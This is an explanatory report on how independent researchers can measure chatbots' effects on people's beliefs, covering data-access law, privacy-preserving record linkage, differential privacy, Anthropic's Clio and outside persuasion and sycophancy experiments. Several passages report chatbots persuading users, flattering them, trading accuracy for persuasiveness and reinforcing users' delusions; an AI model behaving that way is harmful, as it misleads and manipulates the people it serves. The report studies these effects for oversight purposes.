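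Annabell is mainly worried about humanities and social science researchers who work with text and other non-numerical material, and who may have more to lose than someone who wants experiment records. The companies' responses were also opening positions, written before the rules were final. The responses don't include OpenAI's view because ChatGPT wasn't yet a designated service.

Companies interpret the same duty very differently in their catalogues. Meta and Google link to datasets and interfaces they already offered, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu mostly list numerical measures. The online fashion retailer Zalando lists the widest range of data, including A/B tests, so OpenAI will find it harder to claim that such records don't belong in a catalogue. Weller described the catalogues in general as underdeveloped and highly superficial, and GESIS was about to launch a site to monitor them.

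### Other legal routes

The EU's AI Act reaches some providers that Article 40 doesn't. It covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, including Anthropic's and Google's as well as OpenAI's. Since August 2026, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to demand information from these companies and evaluate their models, itself or through independent experts it appoints. It could probably demand the results of a belief experiment if it needed them to check whether a company was following the law. But academics can't make the same demand, and officials have to protect any trade secrets they receive.

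A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, comes closer to addressing beliefs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused. Signatories must assess their most advanced models for harmful manipulation, which includes distorting the beliefs of large populations through persuasion or deception. They must also give some independent evaluators access to those models. Evaluators could use this access to run experiments on recruited participants, similar to DeepMind's manipulation experiments, but the code doesn't give them records of how ordinary users were affected. A default tone that misleads people by accident might not count as manipulation, because the code focuses on strategic influence.

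The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 could eventually help researchers more directly. It lets the government make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. Researchers can't request anything under the Act alone, because the regulations would have to specify who qualifies and what companies must share. The power also covers only services regulated under the Online Safety Act, and a study of whether a chatbot changes opinions on nuclear power might not count as online safety research.

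US senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023. It would have required large platforms to share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved, but Congress passed neither version. Like Minnesota's disclosure law, it targeted services where users see one another's posts, so it probably would not have covered ordinary chatbots.

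State legislators have since begun to regulate chatbots, though mostly to protect people from emotional harm. Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. The report found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing. It also concluded that voluntary commitments by social media companies had largely failed to prevent harm, and recommended that Virginia make transparency compulsory for chatbot companies so that outsiders could gather evidence. The recommendation does not itself give researchers a right to data.

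### What independent researchers report

Without a legal right to data, researchers depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for researchers' access, surveyed its members for *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, published in October 2026. Of the independent AI researchers surveyed, 72% called a lack of transparency from AI developers a major barrier to their work. Among all the researchers surveyed, 55% said their personal safety was getting worse.

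The Coalition's announcement doesn't give the number of respondents. If 50 AI researchers had answered, the margin of error on the 72% would be about 12 percentage points either way. Who was asked probably matters more. People who join a campaign for better access are more likely than other researchers to have had trouble getting it, and the Coalition's members don't take money from large technology companies, so the survey leaves out academics who work with providers. The 72% is the share of members who see secrecy as an obstacle. The share who have asked a provider for particular records and been refused may be much higher or lower. Tech Policy Press, which published much of the commentary on X's case, is also a Coalition member.

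## Linking survey answers to experiment records without exposing conversations

The Danish political scientist can survey ChatGPT users about nuclear power, but she can't tell which of them got the warm tone. OpenAI can, but it doesn't have their survey answers. Matching the two sets of records person by person, called record linkage, would let her check the half-point result at level 3. But if she sends OpenAI her file, it learns the opinions of named customers, and if OpenAI sends her its file, she learns which tone it gave to named people, including many who never took her survey.

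### The privacy objection

Providers have a strong reason to keep conversations from outsiders. Unlike social media posts, which people write for an audience, conversations with a chatbot may include things they have told nobody else. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Clio*, the paper on Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, that about 10% of raw conversations with Claude contained private information, counting anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation.

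Even after names are deleted, a detailed account of a divorce or a bankruptcy may identify someone. It may also describe a spouse, a patient or an employee who never used the chatbot or agreed to the use of their information.

Providers also restrict what their own researchers see. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody on the research team saw the content of users' messages, although most of the team worked at OpenAI. An academic who asked for raw conversations would be asking for more access than that team had. If users thought strangers might read their chats, some would stop asking about an illness or an abusive partner and lose whatever help they were getting.

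This is a convincing case against giving researchers people's conversations without their consent. It hardly applies to the tone experiment, because the political scientist needs only each participant's arm, the date they entered the experiment and the dates of any changes to either version.

Even this short record could let OpenAI work out who gave which answer. If she published her data with the exact second each participant entered the experiment, OpenAI could often identify the participant by looking up that second in its own log. Rounding the times to the nearest week would prevent most such matches.

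### Four ways to match people

Each method below joins the two sets of records, but they require trust in different people.

| Method | What the political scientist gets | What others learn | Whom she and the participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral survey firm | Answers and arms, without names | The firm sees everything; OpenAI learns who took part | The firm |
| Keyed hashes, matched by a third party | Answers and arms, without names | The third party sees the same unnamed data | The third party, not to work with anyone who has the key |
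| Private set intersection | Agreed totals only | OpenAI learns the number of matches and any totals it is due | The software, and OpenAI's honesty about its records |
| Clean room | Approved totals only | OpenAI may see the same totals | The room's operator and whoever approves the queries |

The survey firm needs no cryptography:

1. The firm surveys ChatGPT users about nuclear power. It asks their permission to look up their arm, and for the email address they use with ChatGPT.
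2. It sends OpenAI the addresses without the answers.
3. OpenAI sends back each participant's arm and dates.
4. The firm adds these to the answers, replaces each address with a random number and gives the file to the political scientist.

Participants in the 2020 election study agreed to a similar linkage. Governments also rely on trusted bodies to link sensitive data. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (2025) names the US Census Bureau and France's statistics institute as examples, but adds that such bodies want technology that reduces their own risks. A firm that holds participants' names, opinions and experimental arms together is an attractive target for data thieves.

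If OpenAI were willing to send the invitations, nobody would have to exchange addresses. It could put a random code in each user's survey link and give the survey firm a list matching each code to an experiment arm. The firm wouldn't learn users' names, and OpenAI wouldn't see their answers unless someone sent it the answers with their codes. OpenAI could also reach everyone in a small holdout group, which a panel recruited from the general public can't do.

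### Comparing scrambled addresses

*Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (2025) describes privacy-preserving record linkage, a family of methods in which each database owner encodes sensitive details before anyone compares them. A common way to encode an email address is a hash, a fixed-length string that software computes from the address. The same address always gives the same string, and there is no direct way to turn the string back into the address.

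But anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them all and look for matches. OpenAI has its users' addresses. At ten million hashes a second, a modest rate for modern hardware, it could hash the addresses of 1.2 billion accounts in two minutes and identify every participant.

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so only people with the key can make these guesses. The political scientist and OpenAI must use the same key for their strings to match, so the key protects participants from outsiders but not from OpenAI. Both sides can solve this by sending their hashed lists to a third party that doesn't have the key. The third party joins the answers to the experiment arms, deletes the hashes and passes on the result.

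Patel and Dewri warn that hash-based methods cope well with large datasets but either lack privacy guarantees or have proved vulnerable to attack. The methods also need exact matches, so someone who gives the survey a work email address but uses ChatGPT with a personal one will drop out of the data, as will someone who makes a single typing error. Even so, Mirel, Resnick and colleagues, in *A methodological assessment of privacy preserving record linkage*, tested methods of this kind on survey and administrative data for the US National Center for Health Statistics.

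### Private set intersection

Private set intersection finds the people who appear on two lists without either side revealing its list. Facebook's *Private matching for compute* explains a version based on encryption that gives the same result whichever of two keys comes first. For the tone experiment, it would work like this:

1. The political scientist encrypts her participants' addresses with her secret key. OpenAI encrypts the addresses of the users in its experiment with its own key. They exchange the encrypted lists.
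2. Each side encrypts the other's list a second time, shuffles it and sends it back.
3. An address that was on both original lists now appears as the same doubly encrypted value on both. The two sides can count these values but can't tell which people they stand for.

The researcher needs the average answer in each arm, not just a count of matches. One of Facebook's protocols makes this possible by splitting each matched person's data into two random-looking numbers, one for each side. An answer of 70 might become 912 and −842, which add up to 70 but reveal nothing separately. Software can then calculate with these numbers and reveal only the final totals. Facebook gives as an example a randomised trial like this one, in which one side has the outcomes and the other knows who was in which group.

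Patel and Dewri thought secure calculation of this kind could not handle datasets of thousands or millions of records. Facebook later reported a more encouraging result, with its software producing shares for 5 million records in an hour. The tone experiment would involve only about 1.57 million invited users and 78,400 answers. Facebook also cautioned that much work remained before it could use the technology in its own products.

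The main drawback for research is that the political scientist never sees individual records. She can't plot the answers or notice that someone has coded the scale backwards, and she has to ask OpenAI to run the software again if she wants to try a different analysis. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also warns in *Private set intersection (PSI)* that very small overlaps or repeated queries can expose individuals, and that some versions of the software don't check whether the parties have entered genuine data.

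### The clean room in OpenAI's usage study

OpenAI has already linked its records to outside data about the same people. Chatterji and colleagues studied how ChatGPT use varied with people's jobs and education, using job and education data that a vendor had collected from public sources for about 130,000 users. Both sides placed their data in a clean room, a locked computer system that ran only approved calculations and let neither side view or export the other's records.

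A committee of six co-authors, and then the vendor, had to approve each query. The vendor allowed only results that covered at least 100 users. If the data had included only 99 anaesthesiologists, for example, the output would have hidden them or put them in a broader group such as medical professionals. The vendor deleted its dataset when the study ended.

The political scientist could use the same arrangement, with her survey answers in place of the job data. But six of the paper's seven authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, so the company was mostly approving its own queries. In a belief study, an outsider would write the queries, and OpenAI could refuse to approve awkward ones. The two sides should agree on the main queries in advance and have someone neutral decide on later ones.

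A researcher would learn more in a secure processing environment, which a regulator can require under Article 40. She could examine on screen individual records without names, and staff would check only what she took out.

Even with a minimum group size, someone can work out one person's answer by combining queries that look harmless. Suppose 101 participants have an average answer of 54.00, and the average without one of them, Anna, is 53.54. Both groups meet the 100-person minimum. But the answers total 5,454 with Anna and 5,354 without her, so her answer was 100. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in the pilot study of Claude usage described below. If a report on 100 conversations gives 70% as "low" frustration and 29% as "medium", the one conversation it leaves out must be "high".

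### Differential privacy

Differential privacy closes this gap by adding random noise to every published result. A method of publishing results, M, satisfies ε-differential privacy if this holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, and ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can affect the published result. With ε = 1, changing Anna's answer can make any given result at most 2.72 times as likely. If a snoop knows everyone else's answer and thinks Anna is equally likely to have answered 0 or 100, seeing the published result can make the snoop at most 73% sure of her answer. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 51%.

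To calculate how much noise this takes, suppose the number of people in each arm is fixed and public, so that only the answers need protection. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person can move the average of n answers by at most 100/n. The standard method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. Its scale, b, is the largest change one person can cause, divided by ε:

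b = 100/(nε)

The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × b. The political scientist subtracts one arm's noisy average from the other's, so the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 2b, or 200/(nε). Publishing both averages uses only one ε, because each person is in only one arm.

| Answers per arm | ε | Sampling error of the difference | Standard deviation of the added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
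| 39,200 | 1 | 0.18 points | 0.005 points |
| 39,200 | 0.05 | 0.18 points | 0.10 points |
| 200 | 1 | 2.5 points | 1 point |
| 200 | 0.05 | 2.5 points | 20 points |

With ε = 1, the noise added to protect privacy barely affects the main result. It is about a thirty-fifth of the sampling error, and the chance of detecting a half-point effect stays at 80%.

The more questions she asks about the same people, the more noise each answer needs, because the ε values add up. If the total limit is 1 and she wants 20 results for overlapping groups, such as women, students and daily users, each gets an ε of 0.05. She could still detect the main effect, though her power would fall to about 68%. In a subgroup with 200 people per arm, the noise would cut her chance of detecting a five-point effect from about 52% to about 6%, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms.

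She should therefore decide before the study which few subgroups matter most and use the privacy budget for them. If the effect is concentrated in a small group that nobody named in advance, differential privacy may hide it completely. In that case, a secure environment with strict rules for researchers may be the better choice despite its weaker privacy guarantee.

### Facebook's noisy dataset and the missing Americans

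The largest test of differential privacy in social science was a Facebook dataset for studying how links spread on the platform. Academics obtained it through Social Science One, a project set up in 2018 to give them access to company data. The organisers adopted differential privacy to comply with Facebook's interpretation of privacy law, according to Social Science One's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*.

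The privacy tools took longer to build than the organisers had expected, and the project's funders threatened to withdraw. In September 2019, Social Science One announced a first dataset of about 32 million links. The full version, built by Messing's team at Facebook, followed on 17 January 2020 and included data on what people had seen as well as what they had shared (Messing, 2020, *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release*).

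The full dataset divided views and reactions by month, country, age and gender and, in the United States, by political leaning (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020, *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set*). Many of the resulting cells contain very few people, and noise distorts the data most in those cells. Evans and King (2022) warn in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* that researchers who ignore the noise may find effects that are too small, too large or in the wrong direction. They offer corrections, which are possible because Facebook published how it had generated the noise.

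Facebook also left out links that people had publicly shared fewer than about 100 times. This made both true and false news look like a larger share of what people saw than it was.

The dataset's worst fault was an omission unrelated to privacy protection. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of its US users, those whose political leaning it couldn't classify. By then, researchers had been using the full version for 20 months. People with no clear political leaning probably see different news from committed partisans, so the omission could have distorted any study of what Americans saw. Facebook called it a technical error. It came to light because Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found that the dataset's figures didn't match those in a separate Facebook report on its most widely viewed content.

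### Clio and its first outside users

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is for research that needs the content of conversations. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information.

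When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 5,000 conversations, the share of items with private information fell from about 10% to 1.5% after the first step, and they found none in the final descriptions. They didn't use differential privacy because it is hard to apply to written descriptions, so the evidence for Clio's privacy comes from tests rather than a mathematical guarantee. These privacy protections apply to research, but according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a separate version for enforcing safety rules can trace results back to individual accounts.

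In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, use Clio to study their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that each team studied about 250,000 conversations and received only group descriptions and counts. Anthropic removed or edited less than 5% of the material in each study and told the researchers why.

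The pilot showed that outsiders can choose the questions without reading anyone's chats, but Clio isn't a good way to measure beliefs. Anthropic warns that Claude, when asked to judge every conversation, will do so even when a conversation offers no basis for a judgement. A question about whether users had changed their minds would be prone to this error, which is hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. Teams could test their questions beforehand only on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

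None of the three studies described a randomised comparison either. METR's sample came from the weeks around the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare usage before and after the release, but other things may have changed in those weeks.

A better use of the system would be to link Clio's counts to survey answers. Anthropic has already done something similar for its own research, linking answers from its Economic Index Survey to data on how the same people used Claude (Anthropic, 2026). An outside team's survey could presumably go through the same system, with each user's experimental arm as an extra column. But Anthropic says it would have to reassess the privacy risks before supporting research that follows people over time.

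Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and couldn't. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested their own copy of Clio with invented medical chats and found in *CLIOPATRA* that its layers of protection could fail. They argue that systems like it need formal guarantees. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. The tone experiment's results are easier to protect because they are averages rather than descriptions, and the noise calculation above applies to them directly.

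### People who refuse and people matched wrongly

Even a perfect linkage covers only the people who agree to it, and they may differ from those who refuse, as in the 2020 election study. Suppose 10% of users agree, and the warm tone shifts their answers by 0.2 points but everyone else's by 0.53. The average effect across all users is about half a point, but the political scientist will find an effect of 0.2 points.

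Random assignment still makes her comparison fair among those who agreed, unless the tone affects who agrees. The safest course is to ask for consent before the experiment starts. If it is already running, she should compare agreement rates in the two arms.

Companies may also exclude people. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages. The same rule in the tone experiment would remove many of the most privacy-conscious users, so OpenAI should report how many people it excluded from each arm and why.

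Wrong matches usually make an effect look smaller. If 10% of the answers are linked to another user's record, chosen at random from two equal arms, a difference of 0.5 points shrinks to about 0.45. Some errors have no clean solution. For example, Chatterji and colleagues note that one person may have two ChatGPT accounts. That person might have used both tones.

### Checking the records a provider supplies

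All four methods assume that the provider supplies complete and accurate records. Private set intersection can make errors harder to find, because it hides the records from the person who would check them. The ICO recommends independent audits of what each party enters, and researchers can run several checks of their own.

One way to check the assignment record is to plant test accounts. Before the experiment, the researchers open accounts that the provider can't identify, use them like ordinary customers and save the replies. Later, they check that every account appears in the record and that its replies match the tone listed there. If the record is missing 1% of users at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 test accounts will be missing. The provider would have to agree to this beforehand, since its terms of service may forbid it, and the researchers would have to remove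 the test accounts from their analysis.

Planted accounts work less well when the holdout is small. If it contains 1% of users, only about three of the 300 accounts will be in it. The political scientist could instead ask her participants to put the same question to ChatGPT and send her the reply. Replies vary, so one warm reply from someone in the holdout proves little, but the same pattern across a few hundred participants would suggest that the record is wrong.

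Signed logs make later changes detectable. Each day, the provider computes a hash of its assignment log, signs the hash digitally and deposits it with an independent archive. If someone later alters a row, the log will no longer match the archived hash. The provider should first add a random number to each row, so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash, and then hash each row separately before hashing the list of row hashes. If a user asks the provider to delete their data, it can erase the row and keep the row's hash, and outsiders can still count the deletions. A signature can't show that the log was correct when the provider signed it, so the planted accounts are still necessary.

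A balance test compares the two arms on characteristics that the tone can't have changed, such as users' ages or how many messages they sent before the experiment. Random assignment should make these nearly equal. With 39,200 people per arm, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.02 standard deviations, the same size as the half-point effect. If heavy users had disappeared from only one arm, the test would probably detect it. The researchers should use one combined test or correct for the number of characteristics they compare.

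A balance test can't detect people who are missing equally from both arms. If Facebook's dataset had come from an experiment, it would probably have passed the test, because the error would have removed the same kind of user from both arms. Giglietto caught the error by comparing the data with other figures from the company. The same approach could work for ChatGPT. For example, a random 1% holdout of its 185.6 million monthly search users in the EU should contain about 1.86 million people. If OpenAI supplied records for only 900,000, the political scientist would know to ask about the rest.

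An auditor can check the supplied file most directly by comparing it with the provider's own systems. The six METR employees now working at Anthropic have company hardware and access to internal tools, according to CNA, so providers can give outsiders this kind of access. For a belief study, an auditor would also need permission to open the assignment system, run the export again and publish how many records differed.

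## Studies done without the provider's help

Researchers who get no files, survey links or system access from a provider can still pay people to talk to a chatbot, collect chats that users hand over, or change what consenting users see on a live service.

### Paying people to talk to a chatbot

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, almost as many as the tone experiment needs. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

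In the first experiment, talking to GPT‑4o moved people about nine points towards the position it argued for, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message it had written. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The team also compared two releases of GPT‑4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which it believed were the same size but trained differently after the initial stage. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The comparison required no records from OpenAI because both versions were available to customers. Outsiders can therefore sometimes compare old and new versions, as a holdout does, if the company still offers the old one.

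Studies with recruited participants can also detect small effects. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added only 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. A well-funded outside team can therefore detect an effect of about half a point, which weakens one argument for leaving belief research to providers.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots around real votes. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one side or the other, then compared the two groups on a 0–100 scale.

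| Vote | People compared | Gap between the two groups, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0–3.7) |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 (7.5–12.6) |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 523 | 9.9 (6.7–13.2) |
| Massachusetts ballot on psychedelic drugs | 193 without extreme views | 22.7 (17.0–28.5) |

These gaps are larger than they would be against a neutral control group, because the two chatbots argued for opposite sides. A ten-point gap could mean that each chatbot moved people by five points. When the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland.

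The evidence that the US effect lasted is weaker. Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month later and found that people who had moved further during the conversation were still further from their starting point. By this measure, about a third of the effect remained, or a quarter if everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original view. This is a correlation, though, because how far people moved wasn't randomised. The randomised comparison at follow-up gave a similar figure, 26% of the original gap, or about three quarters of a point, but with fewer people and a smaller effect, it wasn't statistically significant.

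Accounts differ on whether participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they did. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers told US participants that the AI was neutral and explained its real instructions afterwards. The second account is closer to ordinary use, in which people don't expect a chatbot to try to persuade them.

### When the chatbot has no side to argue

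In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 UK residents to research two of four political topics using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT‑4o, Claude or Mistral). Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about all four topics before and after the research. On the topics they had researched, they came to agree more with the true statements and less with the false ones. The researchers found no difference in these changes between people who used chatbots and people who used search engines.

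The title slightly overstates this result. The benefit of doing the research was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13, so the true difference could be as large as half the benefit. The researchers decided in advance to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The interval encloses this range, which they count as support for their conclusion, but to demonstrate equivalence it would have to fit inside the range.

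A second study, of 1,711 people, came close to the tone experiment. Some participants used ordinary GPT‑4o, and others used a version instructed to support whatever they already believed. The researchers again found no significant difference in how people's beliefs changed. But fewer than 500 people used the flattering version, each for one short session. *Invisible Saboteurs* found that the less flattering of two chatbots corrected more wrong beliefs, so it is still unclear whether flattery affects how people's beliefs change.

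One of the authors works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the research wasn't completely independent of providers.

### From a paid session to ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot and largely determined the subject. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that in real life people can often choose whether to engage with a persuasive AI. People also hear competing messages and can ignore a source they dislike.

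In a survey by Luettgau and colleagues just after the UK's 2024 election, about 13% of eligible voters said they had recently used a chatbot for political information. If each of them had one conversation as persuasive as those with GPT‑4o, all in the same direction, their views would shift by an average of nine points. If 40% of that effect lasted a month, the average shift across all voters a month later would be roughly 0.13 × 9 × 0.4, or just under half a point.

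Only the 13% figure describes ordinary use, and it relies on people's memories. A chatbot with no instructions to persuade might have a tenth of the effect, or push different users in opposite directions. But someone who discusses politics with a chatbot every night might change their views much more than someone who does it once for nine minutes. A study that sets the topic and the number of conversations in advance can't measure these effects.

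### Donated chats

Donated chats come from ordinary use, so they show what people discuss when no researcher has set the topic. Outsiders can compare a provider's published rates with the AI Observatory's pool of chats. If severe reality distortion were twice as common as Anthropic reported, the pool should contain about 37 cases rather than 19, and chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. However, the donors may differ from Claude's users, and the pool includes no survey of their beliefs.

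*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages donated by 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion, meaning an impossible or wildly implausible belief.

The researchers wanted to know whether the chatbots merely echoed their users or also reinforced the delusions. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and its influence then fades. After t turns by whichever party it influences, the remaining influence of one message is:

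influence = β × e^(−λt)

Here β is the initial strength of the influence and λ is how fast it fades. The influence of several messages adds up if they come close together. Influence is in log-odds, so an increase of 1.09, for example, roughly triples the odds that the next message endorses a delusion.

| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated influence |
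|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest total influence over time on what it wrote next. A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the data much worse.

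This is evidence that the chatbots' messages helped predict what users wrote next, which isn't the same as causing it. Compared with human raters, the labelling model missed about a fifth of users' delusional messages. A user might hint at a delusion that the labelling model misses, then repeat it more plainly after the chatbot endorses it. In the statistical model, the chatbot would then appear to have influenced a belief that the user already held. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge both the labelling errors and the possibility that something outside the chats explains the pattern.

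The donors came mostly from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. People whom a chatbot had talked out of a strange idea would have little reason to join, so the study can't be used to estimate how often chatbots make delusions worse or better. It also has no comparison group of similar people who used a different chatbot or none.

The researchers rule out an experiment because deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical. A provider could run a safer experiment, without making anyone's chatbot worse, by releasing a less agreeable version to randomly chosen users first and comparing them with the remaining users.

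### Two experiments on X

Outsiders who want to combine random assignment with ordinary use have to change what people see on a live service. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, using a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this affected how people felt about the opposing party.

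Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, also without the company's cooperation. X let users choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the feeds, and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second.

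People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). That equals three points on the tone experiment's scale. They gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties didn't detectably change.

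Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the opinions of people who had been using it. The estimate was 0.017 standard deviations, and its p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal close to 0.12.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed kept following the same accounts, so they still saw such posts. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had originally chosen the chronological feed might also have reacted differently for reasons the surveys didn't capture.

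### Why independence doesn't explain the gap with Meta

The feed experiment with Meta tested only what happens when the algorithm is switched off, and on that question its results agree with the independent study's. The political effect that the independent team found therefore doesn't show that the researchers working with Meta missed one.

| | Feed experiment with Meta | Feed experiment on X |
|---|---|---|
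| Platform | Facebook and Instagram | X, under Elon Musk's ownership |
| Period | Autumn 2020, around a presidential election | Summer 2023 |
| Switching the algorithm off | No detectable effect on political attitudes | No detectable effect on political attitudes |
| Switching it on | Not tested | A shift of 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions |
| Evidence that people kept the assigned feed | The platforms' own records | Mostly participants' own reports |

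The X study also asked about current events, and people may change their minds about those more easily than about party loyalty. X's algorithm favoured conservative content, whereas one that amplified both sides might leave average opinion unchanged. Because the studies differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much of the gap, if any, is due to Meta's involvement.

Working independently still meant that X couldn't choose which outcomes to measure or steer the team away from an awkward question. But it also meant that the researchers could observe the feed setting only for participants who ran their browser extension, 89% of whom had kept the setting they were assigned. They had too few participants to compare subgroups reliably, and X could have changed its algorithm during the study without telling them. The design also depended on a setting that X could have removed.

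The result on X points to a risk for chatbot experiments too. Suppose a provider gives everyone the warm tone for a year, then returns a random group to the old one and finds no difference in beliefs. The warm tone may still have changed people's beliefs, if those changes lasted after it was removed. To detect that, the provider needs a holdout group that never had the warm tone.

### A chatbot version

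An independent team could copy the X design if a chatbot let users set its tone or give it standing instructions. The researchers would recruit people who already used the chatbot and survey them about nuclear power and other topics. They would then ask a random half to add an instruction for warmer, more agreeable replies, and the rest to add an equally long instruction about something harmless, such as spelling. After seven weeks of normal use, everyone would answer the survey again.

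With a sample the size of the X study's, the team could detect an effect of about one point if opinions were as stable as the feelings about political parties measured in 2020. To detect a half-point effect, the team would need about 21,000 people who all kept their instruction. If 15% of the warm group dropped theirs, the effect would shrink to 0.425 points, and the team would need about 29,000 people.

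A browser extension could instead rewrite each reply in a warmer tone before the user saw it. Unlike reordering posts on X, this might make the conversation stop making sense, because the user would answer the rewritten text while the chatbot continued from its original reply. A desktop extension would also miss conversations in a phone app.

Neither design would exactly reproduce the provider's warm tone. A model instructed to be agreeable may flatter more crudely than one trained to be warm, and people who have typed that instruction know what to expect.

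Luettgau and colleagues wrote in 2025 that field data linking chatbot use to people's attitudes and behaviour "remain extremely sparse". The experiments by Hackenburg, Lin and Luettgau don't fill this gap, because people chatted in sessions that researchers arranged. The four-week trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab lasted longer, but it wasn't independent and didn't measure beliefs.

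### Terms of service and a safe harbour

A provider can stop some of this research by enforcing its terms of service. It might treat an extension that records or rewrites replies as forbidden automated access, or close the accounts that researchers use to send daily test questions. Even if the provider never sues, a ban halfway through a seven-week experiment would ruin the study. A university's lawyers might refuse to approve such a study because of the risk.

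The safe harbour that researchers called for in March 2024 would reduce this danger, but it would have to suit belief experiments as well as safety tests. The provider would have to promise not to suspend a team's accounts as well as not to sue, because protection from lawsuits wouldn't help a team that had lost its accounts. The protection should extend to participants, who use their own accounts and could lose years of saved conversations for helping with a study.

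Providers can reasonably object that a researcher collecting thousands of replies looks much like a competitor copying the model or a criminal testing its defences. An independent body could check each team's ethics approval, consent form and data security, then add its accounts to a protected list. The body should keep this list secret unless the provider moves to suspend one of the accounts, because a provider that knew which accounts were in a study could treat them differently.

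In the EU, researchers who qualify under the DSA have some protection when they collect public data, though it's unclear whether a chatbot's replies count as public data. A voluntary safe harbour elsewhere would last only as long as the provider chose to honour it, and it wouldn't give researchers any of the provider's records.

### What outsiders can contradict

Outside studies are most useful for refuting providers' broad claims. If a provider said that its chatbot couldn't change political opinions, the experiments by Hackenburg and Lin would be strong evidence against that claim. If the provider said that a new version was no more persuasive than the last, a team could test both versions on the same topics while both were available. Donated chats could disprove a claim that the chatbot never endorses delusions.

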